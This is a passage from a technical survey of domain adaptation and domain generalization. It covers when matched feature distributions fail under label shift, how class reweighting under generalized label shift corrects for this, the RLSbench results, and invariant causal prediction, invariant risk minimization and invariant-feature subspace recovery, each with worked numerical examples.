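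Gong and colleagues rule out cancellation with a condition of linear independence. For each class, take any weighted combination of its source and target feature distributions, with weights that are not both zero. The resulting functions, one per class, must be linearly independent, leaving out any that are zero. φ must also be non-trivial, which means that the distributions of φ(x) in the different classes are themselves linearly independent. If the class proportions are equal in the two domains, matching the features then makes P(φ(x) | y) match too, and with it the label relation. This gives methods such as Domain Invariant Projection a justification that doesn't rely on covariate shift. (The full theorem also covers unequal proportions, by reweighting the source classes.)

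Suppose a feature in the source domain follows a bell curve around −1 in one class and around 1 in the other, with the same width, and the classes are equally common. If the target also consists of two equally common bell curves and the overall distributions match, the target curves must be centred at −1 and 1 too, but the match doesn't show which class is which. If the classes instead make up 30% and 70% of both domains, the match does show this, because swapping the curves would change the overall distribution. The counterexamples by Zhao and Johansson and their colleagues have equally common classes, so the classes can be swapped without changing the overall distribution.

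A second theorem covers approximate matching. Let J be the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the features, and let θ now be the angle between Δ₀ and Δ₁ in the kernel's feature space. The squared discrepancy between the joint distributions of features and labels is at most

J if θ ≤ 90°, and 2J / sin²θ if 90° < θ < 180°.

The factor in front of J is 8 at 150° and about 66 at 170°. At 180° there is no bound, and both counterexamples have this angle.

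Gong and colleagues argue that such cancellation is rare when labels cause inputs, because nothing then coordinates the changes in the classes' feature distributions. This is convincing for a φ chosen before seeing the data, but training searches for a φ that makes the features match, and a flexible encoder can coordinate the changes itself. In the previous section, all but one of the 10! ways of pairing ten classes violate the condition. θ also depends on the target labels, which are unavailable when we need to measure it.

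In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace both counterexamples to what they call *label-flipping features*. Such features, like x₁ in the quadrant example, correlate positively with a class in one domain and negatively in the other. They write that no practical way currently exists to check whether a matching method has found truly invariant features. Their remedies use several labelled source domains.

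Gong and colleagues also relax their requirement, since few useful features may keep exactly the same distribution in each class. Their second version lets each feature shift and stretch by a different amount in each class, with a penalty that keeps these changes small. They tested it on locating a device from WiFi signals, training on one device and testing on another. In one hallway, 87.7% of its predictions were within three metres of the true position, compared with 78.5% for Domain Invariant Projection and 49.4% without adaptation. But they tuned the settings on a small part of the test domain, which strict unsupervised adaptation doesn't allow.

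*On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) proves that low source error and matched features guarantee well-separated classes only in the source, and argues for an extra loss to separate the target classes too. This loss can help when the target classes overlap, but it can't detect labels that have been swapped between classes. In the quadrant example, x₁ separates the target classes perfectly, but their labels are reversed relative to the source.

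*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) restricts the shift by assuming that a single function h(x), from a limited family of functions, multiplies the input distribution of every class. If the source's class distributions are linearly independent and every class occurs in the target, then h and the target's joint distribution of inputs and labels are identifiable from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Such a shift can make some inputs rarer and others more common, but it can't move a class to inputs where the source never had it, which the sliding map does to both classes. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses several source domains and obtains identifiability by instead assuming that the distributions which change between domains vary along only a few dimensions.

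## What happens when class proportions differ between domains

In the two counterexamples from 2019, the classes are equally common in both domains, so a representation with matched features can still be the right one. This is impossible when class proportions differ, as the first section showed, and every classifier built on matched features then makes mistakes in at least one domain.

### Why matched features cause errors

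Suppose class 1 makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. If φ(x) has the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses only φ(x) outputs class 1 equally often in both. Call this share q. A classifier that outputs class 1 for a share q of the source inputs, when the true share is 0.5, is wrong on at least |q − 0.5| of them. On the target, it is wrong on at least |q − 0.9|. Therefore

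errorₛ + errorₜ ≥ |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9| ≥ 0.4.

A classifier with no source error has q = 0.5, so it is wrong on at least 40% of target inputs. Always answering "class 1" would be wrong on only 10%.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves the case with zero source error. With more than two classes, 0.4 becomes half the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions. If the features match only approximately, we subtract from this the total variation distance between the source and target feature distributions, because q can differ between the domains by at most that much. The argument doesn't require the same φ in both domains, so an encoder that treats source and target differently has the same problem.

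Wu and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with these proportions. Each class was a bell-shaped cloud of points, and its source and target clouds overlapped slightly. DANN, which trains an encoder to make a domain classifier fail, classified 59.1% of target points correctly, close to the 60% limit and far below the 89.4% from training on source data alone. When they made the target classes equally common, DANN's accuracy rose above 99%. They also trained on balanced sets of digits and tested on targets that contained only half of the digits. (USPS is a collection of handwritten digits from US mail.) The last column of the table gives the highest target accuracy possible with perfectly matched features and no source error.

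| Source and target | Classes in the target | Source-only | DANN | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synthetic clouds | 90% class 1 | 89.4% | 59.1% | 60% |
| MNIST to USPS | digits 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 50% |
| MNIST to USPS | digits 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 50% |
| MNIST to USPS | all digits | 66.7% | 78.5% | 100% |
| USPS to MNIST | digits 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 50% |
| USPS to MNIST | all digits | 49.4% | 81.9% | 100% |

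DANN helped when the target contained all ten digits and hurt in the other rows. The 57.6% is above the limit, so the network can't have both matched the features perfectly and fitted the source perfectly in that test. The 28.2% is far below the limit, so DANN must have made many mistakes beyond those that the difference in proportions makes unavoidable.

### The information-theoretic lower bound

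Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. To define it, let a fair coin decide which of two distributions to draw from. The divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the draw gives about the result of the coin toss. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Its square root, d_JS, is a distance. If the class proportions are at least as far apart as the features, then

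errorₛ + errorₜ ≥ ½ [ d_JS(Pₛ(y), Pₜ(y)) − d_JS(Pₛ(φ(x)), Pₜ(φ(x))) ]².

The proof, for two classes, has four steps.

1. The prediction ŷ is a function of φ(x), and processing a draw can't add information about where it came from. The distance between the source and target predictions is therefore at most the distance between the features. This is the *data processing inequality*.
2. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the source and target labels is at most the sum of three distances: from source labels to source predictions, from there to target predictions, and from there to target labels.
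3. Within each domain, the distance between labels and predictions is at most √error. This is because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most the difference between the true and predicted shares of class 1, which is at most the error.
4. Combining these steps shows that √errorₛ + √errorₜ is at least the expression in square brackets. Since √a + √b ≤ √(2(a + b)), squaring gives the result.

For proportions of 50% and 90%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.147. With matched features, the bound is half of that, or about 7 percentage points, compared with 40 from the elementary argument. Most of this gap comes from step 3. For example, if the source error is zero, 50% of target predictions are class 1, while 90% of target labels are. The Jensen–Shannon distance between predictions and labels is then 0.38, but √error is at least 0.63. For two classes and perfectly matched features, the information-theoretic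 bound is never more than half the elementary one, though it can be stronger when the features match only approximately.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes and shows that it applies to CDAN, whose domain head receives the predicted labels along with the features.

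### Target accuracy during training

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training DANN on MNIST, USPS and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), whose class proportions differ somewhat. They reduced every image to 16 × 16 grey pixels and used the same small network for four source–target pairs. On every pair, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

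Further tests made the class proportions more unequal. One removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and used all of USPS as the target. If the ten digits were originally equally common, 0 to 4 would then make up 23% of the source and 50% of the target, and with matched features the source and target errors would add up to at least 27 percentage points. Another test kept only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the source zeros. The decline was more pronounced in both tests.

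These results are consistent with the bound but don't show that unequal proportions caused the decline. The lower bound rises as the features match better, but it only limits how small the errors can be, so it doesn't imply that the actual target error rises during training. Zhao and colleagues didn't run a comparison with equal proportions. The network might have overfitted the source, or the encoder might gradually have paired the wrong classes, which can happen with equal proportions too. The extra tests suggest that the proportions were the cause, but removing digits also left less data to train on.

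Tachet des Combes and colleagues provide better evidence about the cause. They trained two DANN networks on digits whose class proportions differed between source and target, and corrected for the difference in one network by reweighting the source examples. The networks were otherwise the same. The uncorrected network's target accuracy fell after a few passes through the data, as its encoder moved classes that were more common in the target onto classes that were less common there. The corrected network's accuracy kept rising.

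### Reweighting the source classes

The correction rests on an assumption called *generalized label shift*. A representation φ satisfies it if

Pₛ(φ(x) | y) = Pₜ(φ(x) | y) for every class y.

This is label shift applied to the features instead of the inputs. The same condition defines the conditional invariant components of Mingming Gong and colleagues. Unlike feature matching, it is compatible with a perfect classifier when the class proportions differ. For instance, if φ(x) is the true label, the condition holds for any proportions.

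Under generalized label shift, the overall feature distributions differ only because the classes are mixed in different proportions. Weighting each source example by the usual label-shift weight for its class, w_y = Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y), removes the difference. If class 1 makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, the weights are 1.8 for class 1 and 0.2 for class 0. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore train the domain head to compare target features with reweighted source features.

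The target proportions are unknown, so they estimate the weights from the classifier's predictions. Suppose the classifier gets 90% of class 1 and 80% of class 0 right in the source. Under generalized label shift, the same rates apply in the target, so it outputs class 1 for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% of target inputs. Simply counting predictions would give 83% instead of 90%. But the source labels show how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, which gives two equations:

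0.45 w₁ + 0.10 w₀ = 0.83
0.05 w₁ + 0.40 w₀ = 0.17.

The coefficients on the left are the shares of source examples with each combination of prediction and true class. Solving the equations gives the correct weights, w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2. With limited data, an exact solution can give unstable or negative weights, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues find the non-negative weights that fit best and update them after each pass through the data.

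The estimate is correct if generalized label shift already holds, but the encoder is still learning the φ meant to satisfy it. Suppose the encoder first matches the features with both weights at 1, and the classifier makes no source errors. It then outputs class 1 for half of the target inputs, and the equations give w₁ = w₀ = 1 again, even though these weights are wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove more generally that if the source error is zero and some set of weights makes the features match, the method estimates those weights. They describe this as stability and acknowledge that the weights need not converge to the true ones.

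*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) raises the related concern that the data may not identify a model that combines both kinds of shift with a learned representation. Suppose the target has two clusters, with 90% and 10% of the points, and neither overlaps with the source. An encoder could map the large cluster to the source's class 1 and the small one to class 0, with weights of 1.8 for class 1 and 0.2 for class 0. Another encoder could swap both the classes and the weights. The reweighted features match and the source error is zero in both cases, but the two encoders predict opposite labels for the target.

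Tachet des Combes and colleagues exclude the wrong solution by assuming that the feature space divides into one region per class, and that each class stays in its own region in both domains. Matching the reweighted features then implies generalized label shift, under which the source and target errors add up to at most twice the highest error rate for any single class in the source. But without target labels, nobody can check whether the target classes are in the right regions.

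They tested the method on transfer between MNIST and USPS after removing 70% of the examples of half the source classes. DANN averaged 83.2%, and source-only training 75.7%. Using the true weights in the domain loss raised DANN's accuracy to 94.4%, while using weights only in the label loss raised it to 84.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from no longer forcing the wrong distributions to match. With estimated weights, the full method still gained 9.3 points over DANN. It also beat DANN on all 100 further digit tasks with different subsets of classes, and the gains were larger when the class proportions differed more. Each score is the highest target accuracy reached during training, which can't be identified without target labels. This makes all the scores too high and probably favours DANN, whose accuracy declines after its peak.

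The weights also require every class to occur in the source, because w_y divides by Pₛ(y). *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) extends the theory to domains with different sets of classes, where either domain may contain classes that the other lacks. Its bound on the target error has four terms.

### Requiring only that the source cover the target

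Wu and colleagues avoid estimating the target proportions by replacing the match with a weaker condition:

Pₜ(φ(x)) ≤ (1 + β) · Pₛ(φ(x)) at every feature value.

With β = 0, this is ordinary feature matching. With a larger β, any feature value may be up to 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source, and there is no limit on how much rarer it may be. In the 50/90 case, a perfect classifier is possible once 1 + β reaches 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.

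One way to train for this condition is to replace DANN's domain loss with a distance that is zero whenever the condition holds. In one version, the domain head scores the source examples in each batch, and the comparison uses only the fraction 1/(1 + β) scored as most similar to the target, which is a third of them when β = 2.

On the synthetic clouds, this version reached 99.9% accuracy with β at 0.5, 2 and 4. Training probably didn't fully enforce the condition at β = 0.5. If the condition had held exactly with no source error, at most 1.5 × 50% = 75% of target predictions could have been class 1, so the target error would have been at least 15%. Another version, which uses a transport distance, averaged 66.4% at β = 2, with a spread of 41 points between runs.

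With MNIST as the source and only the digits 0 to 4 in the USPS target, the sorting version reached 81.0% at β = 4, better than source-only training. With the digits 5 to 9, it got about 49% at β = 1 and β = 2, ten points worse than source-only training, although β = 1 is large enough in principle. Unlabelled data don't directly show how large β should be. A large value also weakens the guarantee, because the target error can be up to 1 + β times the source error even if everything else goes well.

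The relaxed condition also permits more wrong matches. In the previous section's example, the two classes make up 30% and 70% of each domain, so exact matching can't swap them. The relaxed condition allows the swap once 1 + β reaches 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3.

Wu and colleagues rule out such swaps by assuming that the target consists of connected clusters, each with a single label, and that every cluster overlaps with the source. For example, the source might contain small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target medium-sized and large ones. A continuous φ can't split a connected cluster into two parts with a gap between them. So if φ clearly separates the source classes and the relaxed condition holds, each target cluster gets the class of the source examples it overlaps. The assumption doesn't cover completely separate domains, such as plain digits and digits on colour photographs.

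The bound of Johansson and colleagues from the previous section also requires coverage instead of a match. Its penalty for poor coverage is the *support sufficiency divergence*, which for discrete features is

Σ max(Pₜ(z) − Pₛ(z), 0), summed over the feature values z with Pₛ(z) < ε.

If φ(x) is the true class in the 50/90 case, the divergence is 0 for any ε up to 0.5, while the total variation distance is 0.4. The bound's weights on the source error are again 1.8 and 0.2, but they apply to feature values instead of classes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues object that such weights are much harder to estimate, since class weighting needs only one weight per class, while features are often continuous and high-dimensional.

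A small threshold ε allows very large weights, so a few source examples can dominate the estimate, but a larger ε means more of the target counts as uncovered. The divergence is also hard to minimise by gradient descent because it depends on whether a density is above or below a threshold. Johansson and colleagues suggest a smoother substitute.

### Why matching within each class is not enough

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, ask whether a better φ could solve the problem without any weights. They show that if the class proportions differ, φ can't match the features both overall and within each class, unless the class distributions are linearly dependent. If the features match within each class, the difference between the overall distributions is

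Σ [ Pₛ(y) − Pₜ(y) ] · P(φ(x) | y), summed over the classes.

The factors in brackets are not all zero, and linear independence means that the sum can't be zero either.

Even when φ satisfies generalized label shift, a classifier trained on the source can have the wrong decision rule for the target because the class proportions still differ. Suppose the feature is a single number that, in both domains, is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and has mean 1 in class 1 and mean −1 in class 0. If the classes are equally common in the source, the best threshold there is 0, which gives an error of 15.9% in each domain. If class 1 makes up 90% of the target, moving the threshold to its best value there, about −1.1, reduces the target error to 7.0%. If the classes don't overlap in feature space, the threshold doesn't need to be adjusted.

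Luo and Ren prove that class weights close this gap. For a loss between 0 and 1, the reweighted source error and the target error differ by at most

2 · [ distance between reweighted and target class proportions + average distance between the features within a class ],

where both distances are total variation. With the correct weights and generalized label shift, both terms are zero, and a classifier that is optimal on the reweighted source is also optimal on the target among classifiers that use φ(x). They call this correction "sufficient", but the proof takes the match within each class as given, and finding such a match without target labels is the hard part.

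### RLSbench: 560 pairs of domains

In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested how well adaptation methods perform when both the class proportions and the inputs within each class change. They used 56 source–target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including satellite photographs, tumour scans and hospital readmissions. The original class proportions differed little between domains, so they kept the source fixed and resampled the target at four levels of severity, drawing the new proportions at random. With the original proportions as a fifth level and two random draws per level, this gave 560 pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models with 13 methods, and chose the settings and stopping points without target labels.

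When the proportions changed little or not at all, the methods often beat source-only training. At the most severe level, nearly all of them did worse than source-only training on images. The exception was Noisy Student, which repeatedly retrains a network on its own predicted labels. Some methods, including CDAN, had less trouble on text. The reweighted versions of DANN and CDAN from Tachet des Combes and colleagues improved on the originals but still often did worse than source-only training under severe shifts.

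Garg and colleagues then added two simple corrections, which work with almost any method:

1. Before each pass through the data, resample the source so that all classes are equally common, and resample the target so that all *predicted* classes are equally common.
2. After training, estimate the target proportions from the classifier's mistakes on the source and its predictions on the target. Multiply each predicted class probability by the estimated proportion and rescale the results to add up to 1.

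Resampling only partly removes the conflict between matched features and class proportions, because some predicted labels are wrong. The classifier above gets 90% of class 1 and 80% of class 0 right. If 90% of the target examples belong to class 1, resampling lowers that share to about 75%. With matched features, the errors on the resampled data then add up to at least 25 percentage points, compared with 40 before resampling. Further passes can lower this minimum if the predictions improve. The other correction adapts the decision rule, which in the bell-curve example moves the threshold from 0 to −1.1.

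Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the proportions changed a lot, and altered it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same. This is encouraging because the estimate of the target proportions assumes strict label shift, which most of the 560 pairs violate. Existing methods with these corrections also did better than methods designed for unequal proportions.

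The best method depended on the type of data. With both corrections, FixMatch, which trains on the network's confident predictions for altered images, did best overall on images, and CDAN did best on tables. Source-only training with a reweighted classifier, which doesn't match features, did best on text.

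## Using several training domains to find features with a stable relation to the label

Reweighting the classes corrects for different proportions, but it still assumes that the features relate to the labels within each class in the same way across domains. With labelled data from several domains, we can test part of this assumption by checking whether a feature has the same relation to the label in all of them. We still have to assume that the relation holds in the target domain, but a feature whose relation already changes among the training domains is a poor candidate for a stable feature.

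Most of this work aims at *domain generalization*, which means training a model on several labelled domains for use in a domain with no available data. Researchers in this area usually call the domains "environments".

Suppose the two-feature example has a second source domain. Feature b matches the label 95% of the time in the first source and 91% in the second, while a matches it 90% of the time in both. Ordinary training on the pooled data still favors b, because b's average error is only 7%, compared with 10% for a. But comparing the two sources shows that b is the unstable feature, which we couldn't learn from one source alone.

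### Testing every subset of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. They assume that some set S* of input features determines the label through the same equation in every domain,

y = μ + Σ γₖxₖ + ε, summed over the features k in S*,

where the noise ε is independent of the features in S* and has the same distribution everywhere. The distribution of the inputs can change in any way. The assumption therefore concerns only the label relation and doesn't require the features to match.

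The procedure has three steps.

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test the hypothesis that its relation to the label is the same in all domains.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Output the features that all of these subsets have in common.

The faster of their two tests fits one linear regression to the pooled data and computes the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted labels. It rejects a subset if the mean or variance of the residuals differs significantly between one domain and the rest.

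If the test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability the output contains only features from S*. The output is an intersection, so it can include a feature outside S* only if the test rejected S*. This guarantee holds for any number of domains, but the output may be empty.

With one domain, the output should always be empty, because the empty subset passes when there is no second domain where the label's distribution could differ. The output is also empty in the two-feature example. The label is a fair coin flip in both sources, so the empty subset passes along with {a}, and the two subsets have no feature in common.

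Now suppose that a causes y, that y causes b, and that a equals 1 in 50% of cases in the first source and 80% in the second. The empty subset fails because the label is 1 in 50% of cases in the first source and 74% in the second. The subset {b} also fails because, among cases with b = 0, the label is 1 in 5% of cases in the first source and 22% in the second. Keeping both features fails too, which leaves only {a}. The procedure could identify a only because a's distribution changed, which is the kind of difference that feature matching is designed to remove.

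Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity varied more in the experiments with knockouts than in those without, so the empty subset failed. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant.

How the data are split into domains also matters. A random split produces domains with the same distribution, so the procedure gains no information from it. Splitting by a variable that the label influences can create differences between domains that are unrelated to the features. Peters and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when the data are split by any variable that is not an effect of the label, such as one that precedes the label in time.

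### Why direct causes have a stable relation to the label

The word "causal" in the name comes from the standard assumption that each variable has its own causal mechanism, and that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. If the domains differ in the mechanisms of the inputs but not in the label's, the label depends on its direct causes in the same way in every domain. Given the values of all its direct causes, the label doesn't depend on how those values came about.

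Suppose the label is the size of a harvest, which depends on rainfall and fertiliser. A drier region has a different distribution of rainfall, but the same amounts of rain and fertiliser still produce the same harvest on average. The relation between rainfall alone and the harvest is less stable, because it changes if farmers in the new region use more fertiliser. An effect of the harvest, such as the local price of grain, can predict it well in one region and badly in another with different trade rules. Peters and colleagues point out that the relation between the features and the label need not be stable if the features include only some of the direct causes, or if they are indirect causes.

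If the mechanism that produces the label changes, for example because of a new variety of seed, even the full set of direct causes will not have a stable relation to the label. Hidden variables that affect both the label and its causes can also make this relation unstable.

### Invariant risk minimization

Testing subsets is hard to apply to photographs. Thirty features already have over a billion subsets, and a single pixel is not a cause of anything interesting. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore learn a representation φ instead of selecting inputs. Their objective is

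minimise Σ lossₑ(w ∘ φ) over φ and w, summed over the training domains e,
subject to: w is the best classifier on φ(x) in every training domain.

With the squared or logarithmic loss, the average label at a given value of φ(x) determines the best prediction from that value. The constraint therefore requires this average to be the same in all domains where that value occurs. For a binary label, this is the right-hand half of the subspace assumption, applied to the training domains.

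Whether the constraint rejects b in the two-feature example depends on the loss. If we only count mistakes, "output b" is the best classifier on b in both sources, so the constraint accepts b. With the squared loss and the values coded as −1 and 1, the best prediction at b = 1 is 0.9 in the first source and 0.82 in the second, so the constraint rejects b.

Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, describe a similar problem with another objective, which rewards representations that place each class in its own subspace. They add the condition that the same "coding operator" must be optimal in every training domain. A representation that uses only an unstable feature satisfies this condition exactly, yet its classifier can be wrong on almost every test example once the feature's correlation with the label reverses.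 The shared optimum must therefore also be one that shifts when the feature's relation to the label does.

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the need for the constraint with a regression example. Let x₁ have variance σ², let y be x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let x₂ be y plus noise of variance 1. The training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. When x₁ is the only input, its best weight is 1 in both domains. With both inputs, the best weight on x₂ is 0.91 in one domain and 0.95 in the other, so ordinary training relies heavily on x₂ and fails in a new domain where x₂ arises differently. Minimising the worst loss among the training domains doesn't help, since under mild conditions this amounts to minimising a weighted average of their losses. Feature matching fails because the distribution of x₁ changes. Invariant causal prediction fails too, because it requires the noise in y to have the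 same distribution in every domain.

### The practical penalty

The constraint is hard to enforce during training because it contains one optimisation problem per domain. Arjovsky and colleagues show that the obvious substitute, a penalty on the distance between w and the best classifier in each domain, is discontinuous at the solution they want. If φ keeps a tiny multiple of x₂, the best classifier compensates with a huge weight on it.

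Their practical version, IRMv1, lets φ output the prediction itself and treats w as a single number that multiplies it. The objective becomes

Σ [ lossₑ(φ) + α · (slope of lossₑ(w · φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

If scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in some domain, the slope of that domain's loss with respect to the scale is not zero, and the objective adds a penalty.

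In the two-feature example, with half the squared difference as the loss, the predictor 0.8a has zero slope in both training domains and a total loss of 0.36. The predictor 0.86b has a total loss of 0.26 and slopes of −0.034 and 0.034. These slopes are so small that the objective is lower for 0.8a than for 0.86b only if α is above about 42. The closer the training domains are to each other, the weaker the evidence against b and the larger α has to be.

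Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored-MNIST, where colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training domains but is usually wrong in the test domain.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| best possible from the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

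IRMv1 recovered most of the accuracy of a network trained without the colours. *Invariant Risk Minimization* acknowledges that matching P(φ(x) | y) across the domains could in principle have worked equally well, because the digits and the class proportions were the same in every domain.

### A predictor that passes the penalty everywhere

IRMv1 checks only whether one scaling factor is optimal, which is a much weaker condition than having the same relation to the label in every domain. Kamath and colleagues show the difference with another pair of two-bit environments. The digit is wrong 10% of the time in every domain. The colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain. The table gives half the mean squared error.

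| Method | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| scaling constraint only | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The scaling constraint gives a worse test loss than ordinary training. The predictor it selects still uses the colour, since it outputs 0.96 when the digit and the colour both indicate class 1, but 0.29 when only the digit does.

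More training domains wouldn't remove this solution. For a fixed predictor, the slope is a linear function of how often the colour is wrong, so a slope that is zero at 20% and 25% is zero at every other rate, including the test domain's 90%. The predictor therefore satisfies the scaling constraint in all domains of this kind, although its loss differs between them. Its values depend only on how often the digit is wrong, so it also satisfies the constraint in the two-feature example, with a as the digit and b as the colour.

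All three predictors in this example choose the label the digit indicates, so each is wrong on 10% of test cases. The squared loss is higher only because the predictor is overconfident when the colour agrees with the digit and underconfident when it doesn't.

Kamath and colleagues raise two further objections that apply even to the full constraint. An invariant predictor can have different losses in different domains, so the one with the lowest training loss may not do best in other domains. In a finite sample, the average labels also differ slightly between domains by chance, so a representation that is exactly invariant in the full distributions can violate the constraint on that sample.

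### How many domains the linear case needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study how the number of training domains affects which features are learned. In their model, each input is a function of stable features, whose distribution within each class is the same in every domain, and dₑ unstable features, whose class means and variances depend on the domain. All features are normally distributed within each class, and the class proportions don't change. If the input is a linear function of these features, the lowest-loss solution under the full constraint with a linear φ uses only the stable features when there are more than dₑ training domains. With dₑ domains or fewer, it always uses unstable features.

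Suppose there is one stable feature with mean 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0, and two unstable features whose means in class 1 are (2, 0) in the first domain and (0, 2) in the second. The means in class 0 are the negatives of these, all variances are 1, and the classes are equally common. The sum of the two unstable features has mean 2 in class 1 and −2 in class 0 in both domains, so its relation to the label is stable in the training data. Adding this sum to the stable feature reduces the training error from 15.9% to 4.2%. If the unstable means in class 1 are (−2, −2) in the target domain, this classifier misclassifies 95.8% of cases there, while the stable feature alone still misclassifies 15.9%.

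A third training domain with means (2, 2) would expose the problem, because the sum would have mean 4 in class 1 there. The only combination of the two unstable features with the same mean in all three domains gives both features zero weight.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already given roughly d − r + d/r as a sufficient number of domains for a linear representation φ, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of φ. For d = 10 and r = 5, this gives seven domains. With five stable and five unstable features, the condition of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires six. Two domains were enough for Colored-MNIST, where colour was the only unstable feature. Photographs probably have far more unstable features than any existing dataset has domains.

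### Finding the stable subspace from class means

In the linear model, we can find the stable subspace without training a classifier under a constraint. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) introduces two algorithms for this. ISR-Mean uses the mean of the inputs within a class, and ISR-Cov uses their covariance.

The example above shows why the means are enough. With the stable feature written first, the class-1 means in the three domains are (1, 2, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 2). Their differences are zero in the first coordinate and span both unstable directions, so only the stable feature's direction is perpendicular to all of them. With just the first two domains, the only difference is (0, −2, 2), which is also perpendicular to the sum of the unstable features. The method would then keep that misleading sum, as invariant risk minimization does.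 The argument also holds when the inputs are a linear mixture of the features, because a direction perpendicular to every difference in the mixed data depends only on the stable features.

ISR-Mean therefore needs dₛ + 1 domains to obtain dₛ independent differences, where dₛ is the number of unstable dimensions. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023) extend the method to k classes, which requires only about dₛ/k + 1 domains because each class contributes its own differences. With 20 unstable dimensions and ten classes, three domains are enough instead of 21. Their version for regression needs dₛ + 1 domains.

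The number of domains ISR-Cov needs does not grow with the number of unstable dimensions. Suppose the unstable features have variance 1 within each class in one domain and 4 in another, while the variance of the stable feature stays the same. The difference between the two covariance matrices is zero in the stable direction and positive in all the unstable ones, so two domains are enough to identify the whole subspace. If the variances were equal in both domains, ISR-Cov could not identify the subspace, even if their class means were far apart.

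Both algorithms avoid local minima and can run on the features of a trained network. The 2022 paper reports that using them this way raised worst-case accuracy on three image and text datasets. The proofs then apply only if the network's features are a linear mixture of the stable and unstable factors. The algorithms also treat a direction as stable merely because it did not change among the training domains.

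### Why the count of domains doesn't carry over to nonlinear features

In the linear model, each training domain removes some of the wrong solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this can fail when φ is nonlinear. Their φ outputs only the stable features when an input is near a class mean of one of the training domains, and all the features otherwise. Almost all training data lie near those means, so the penalty is tiny. Almost all data from a distant test domain lie elsewhere, where the predictor is the one that ordinary training would produce.

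With 100 unstable features of variance 1, one version of this predictor differs from the ideal one on at most about four training inputs in a million, too few to notice in a typical dataset. But if the class means of the test domain are at least 44 away from those of all five training domains, roughly four times the usual distance between a point and its own class mean, the predictor makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained one on at least 99.9% of test inputs. If the unstable correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on almost all test inputs.

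The proof shows that such a solution exists and has a near-optimal penalised objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. The construction also relies on training domains that barely overlap with the test domain, as Kamath and colleagues note, so φ can in effect memorise where the training data lie. Still, the penalty doesn't steer training away from the solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives, including methods that penalise differences in loss between the domains.

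### Ordinary training on realistic benchmarks

Methods based on invariance also frequently perform worse than ordinary source training, according to Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026). They cite two earlier papers as evidence. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), which introduced the DomainBed benchmarks, found that ordinary training achieves state-of-the-art results with current networks and data augmentation. Nastl and Hardt's *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024) asked a related question about tabular data.

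Their first reason is that the available source domains usually don't determine which features are invariant. Their second is that a predictor restricted to invariant features may be weak on the particular target, since discarding an unstable feature can greatly reduce accuracy if that feature happens to change little.

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest a third reason, which applies to many image datasets. People often label the images by looking at them, so P(y | x) hardly changes between domains. If some classifier is correct in all domains, low training error on varied data is a sensible goal in itself. They expect invariance to help more when the label comes from another source, such as when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result.

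Another possibility is that the methods impose the wrong condition. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three causal structures and the condition that suits each:
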